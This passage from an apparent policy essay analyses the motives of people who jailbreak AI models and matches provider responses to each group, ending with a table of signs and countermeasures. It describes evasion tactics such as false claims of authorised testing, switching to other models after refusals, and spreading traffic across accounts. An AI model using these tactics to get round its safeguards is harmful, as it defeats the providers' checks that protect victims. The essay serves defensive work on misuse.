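The share of jailbreaking accounts that are criminal matters as much as the detector, and it differs by subject. If 10% of the accounts asking for ransomware were criminal, two thirds of those the same detector flagged would be criminal. This is another reason to rate the harm first, since the rating also shows which group of accounts to compare with. A provider can estimate the share by fully investigating a random sample of jailbreaking accounts, whether or not the detector flagged them. If about 1% are criminal, a sample of 500 would contain only about five criminal accounts, so the estimate would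 be rough.

The label "criminal" could cover a fraudster who buys access, an extortionist who uses the model directly and some extremists, so it doesn't correspond to any one of the three attacker classes. The remaining accounts also need sorting, because a warning that suits a hobbyist may only annoy a novelist whose request the model should have accepted.

### Motives that mix and change

One operation can include people with different motives. OpenAI found a group of accounts writing comments in support of Konstantin Rudnev, an alleged cult leader under arrest in Argentina. Some Russian-speaking users in the group also produced promotional material for women's groups, with references to shamanism and yoga, which suggests they may have been followers. A user in Pakistan was working for hire, with instructions to make each fake account post 20 times a day. Losing the contract would probably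 stop the hired user but not a follower.

Money and ideology can also mix within one account. A user linked to Rybar, a pro-Russian media network, wrote political comments that appeared on X and Telegram. The same user had ChatGPT translate a list of services that Rybar could sell to clients, and worked on proposals for interference campaigns in Africa, one with a budget of up to $600,000 a year. Picking one motive would lose useful information, so it would be better for a reviewer to record both and ask which of them each possible response would affect.

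Trim, who gave away a guide to jailbreaking Claude in March 2026, was promoting a product by June. Infosecurity Magazine's *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform* reports that the March guide named other models to try when Claude refused. Someone who enjoys beating a particular model has less reason to include such advice, so it may have been an early sign that Trim cared more about results than about beating Claude. This is easier to see in hindsight, and many people who write guides never sell anything. A provider should date its judgement of a person's motive and review it when the person's conduct changes.

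Techniques also move between people whose motives stay the same. Ryan Aliapoulios, who wrote a 2026 account of this for Open Measures, a company that monitors online platforms, told IT Brew that jailbreaking had grown from a niche interest into an ecosystem with a division of labour between sites. People discover methods on 4chan, develop them together on Discord and sell the results on Telegram. People use X mainly for promotion, and it leads users to the other sites, though Aliapoulios called this last point more a subjective interpretation than a finding from data.

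Even if this account is right, the site people use is a poor guide to their motives. The far-right groups that Molas and Lopes studied also traded jailbreaks on 4chan and Telegram. Open Measures also has a commercial interest, since its *In 2026, New Threats Are Emerging on 6 Platforms* (2026) recommends its own product for watching Telegram and five other sites. It reports that activity matching its keywords rose fourfold in a year in channels where brokers trade stolen accounts. That rise may reflect more talk or advertising as well as more sales.

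Some people belong to several communities. GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, describes an overlap between cybercriminals and violent extremists in a loose online network called the Com, and argues that people who belong to both carry AI techniques from one group to the other. One guide that has circulated in the Com for years covers both card skimming and extortion. Since the groups share methods through such guides, it is plausible that they also share jailbreaks.

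Criminals also share jailbreaks for free, so free sharing is not good evidence that someone is a hobbyist. Security specialists told Axios that users of hacker forums regularly trade jailbreaks and compare models (*AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier*, 2026).

### The case for ignoring motive

If motives are this hard to establish, a provider might do better to base its defences on harm alone. A recipe for nerve gas is equally dangerous whoever asks for it, and anyone can lie about why they want it. The extortionist who used Claude Code claimed to be an authorised tester, and Boko Haram's units disguised their requests as legitimate projects. If a model gave better answers to people with good motives, attackers would quickly learn which motives to claim. To judge motive, staff must also read more of people's conversations, and they will wrongly suspect some people whose interests are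 unusual but lawful.

This argument is right when a provider is deciding whether to give an answer. Neither the Forum's draft nor Anthropic's severity scale gives points for motive. A stated or inferred motive should never unlock something the provider would otherwise block, though verified identity and authorisation sometimes can.

Content safeguards also have to come first in practice. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) announced a minimum standard under which a leading model should withstand public attacks that other developers have already learned to stop. If a model fails that standard, both beginners and professionals will get through, and no team of investigators could keep up with them.

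But treating everyone alike also restricts legitimate users. In July 2026 Anthropic said it expected to block penetration testing, exploit development and similar work on Fable 5 for everyone until it had better ways to limit access to known good actors. Many security professionals do this work every day, and the company accepted that they would lose the model's help because it could not yet tell them apart from attackers. That is a reasonable choice for a powerful model, even though the loss is large.

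Even a scale based on harm can depend on a judgement about people. Anthropic's scale gives a lower score to jailbreaks that a "trusted reporter" keeps confidential, so staff have to decide which reporters to trust.

Motive matters more for choosing incentives, rules and penalties than for deciding whether to answer a request. A bounty may attract a hobbyist, and a change in the rules may satisfy a novelist, but neither is likely to stop a reseller. A warning might be enough for a curious student, but a business that expects bans will have replacement accounts ready, so the provider may need to sue.

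Motive also helps predict who will persist. Check Point Research found that criminals on forums, at every skill level, were looking into running their own models to avoid moderation and bans. A hobbyist is less likely to do this, because a private model that never refuses gives them no puzzle to solve.

One of OpenAI's cases shows what a provider can miss if it considers only the harm of each request. In October 2025 a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, and the model refused. About two weeks later the user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign. A provider that judged the requests separately would have seen a successful refusal followed by a routine editing request. Investigators connected the two and saw that the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT's help.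 They then searched for a hashtag mentioned in the report and found it on several sites, although hardly anyone had engaged with the posts.

Conduct is also harder to fake than words. Anyone can claim to be a hobbyist, but a reseller who behaved like one would have to stop serving customers. The reseller can still spread the traffic over many accounts so that each looks ordinary, but this takes money and effort, and detection is still possible. Where faking remains easy, the provider should choose responses that give the faker little. A criminal who poses as a well-meaning researcher to claim a bounty at least gives the provider a jailbreak to fix, though they may keep using it until it is fixed.

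### People the three classes miss

State operators are doing a job and may have no personal interest in the puzzle, the cause or the price of access. The user who wrote about African politics passed on edits and feedback from a manager, and the Chinese user described hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and locally run models such as DeepSeek and Qwen. Banning one employee's account will not end such an operation, so the provider should expect replacements and share what it has learned with other companies and the targets. However, those descriptions came from the operators' own reports, and people may exaggerate in status reports to their superiors.

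The defence should change most for people in crisis. Someone thinking about suicide may ask about methods and repeatedly reword the question after a refusal. An account monitor could mistake that persistence for an attack. The provider should still withhold the method, but a ban could cut the person off at a dangerous moment. The model should respond to the distress and direct the person to human help, and staff should review the account for safety before they consider any penalty. Some people will feign distress to get an answer, but they gain nothing if the method stays blocked.

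A personal grudge can also lead someone to jailbreak a model, for example to make sexual images of a former partner. This person may make only one request, which monitoring may miss, so the filter has to block it.

### Choosing a response and checking it

How sure a provider must be before acting depends on the harm at stake and how easily it can undo a mistake. A 15% chance that an account belongs to a criminal could justify pausing the account during an investigation if it has obtained usable instructions for a biological weapon, but would not justify a permanent ban over a few phishing emails. With less dangerous material, staff can start by limiting the account or asking the user to explain, then see how the user responds. An honest developer can often name an employer or a product, but a criminal may invent one, so staff should check the explanation against the account's history.

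Appeals reveal only some mistakes. People who were doing something embarrassing may open another account instead of appealing, and criminals will appeal if they lose nothing by it. A provider should therefore have a second reviewer judge a random sample of closed cases without seeing the first decision. It should also examine some accounts that the detector never flagged, to learn about the criminals the detector misses.

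Staff can test their judgement of motive by writing down a forecast for each case, such as "will stop if we fix the rule" or "will return within a month", and checking it later. If the forecasts are no more accurate than guesses based on harm alone, the provider should stop spending money on them. Some people will return under identities the provider can't link to them, so the forecasts will look more accurate for careless users than for careful ones.

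The signs in the table are reasons to look closer, and none of them is enough to identify a class.

| Class | Signs | Response | Likely failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Challenge-seeker | Bursts of small variations, unrelated targets, little use of the output | Fix the method; offer a bounty or reporting channel; warn before banning | The method is already public, or the fix becomes the next puzzle |
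| Objector: frustrated user | One kind of lawful request, and no further attempts once it succeeds | Correct the rule or the model; explain the refusal | The user leaves for a paid service before anything changes |
| Objector: opponent of filters | Public arguments against the rules, published jailbreaks | Block the method; publish rules and data; accept reports without an NDA | The person keeps publishing because the provider still controls content |
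| Objector: extremist | Propaganda or attack planning, help from other banned users | Block the output; ban linked accounts; report threats to the police | The group moves to another tool, or staff ban a researcher by mistake |
| Buyer | Requests that arrive through someone else's account | Judge each request; offer lawful services where demand is lawful | The provider sees the seller and never identifies the customer |
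| Reseller | Unrelated conversations with the same added instructions, stolen keys, quick replacement of banned accounts | Ban quickly; make accounts costlier to replace; sue large operators | The service switches to another model |
| Criminal using the model directly | Requests that form stages of one operation, victims' data | Block the output; preserve evidence; warn victims; ban the account | Staff believe a false claim of authorised testing |
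| State operator | Office hours, managers' instructions, fake organisations | Ban linked accounts; share findings with other companies and targets | The operation continues on locally run models |
| Person in crisis | Distress, repeated questions about self-harm | Withhold the method; direct the person to human help | An automatic ban cuts the person off |
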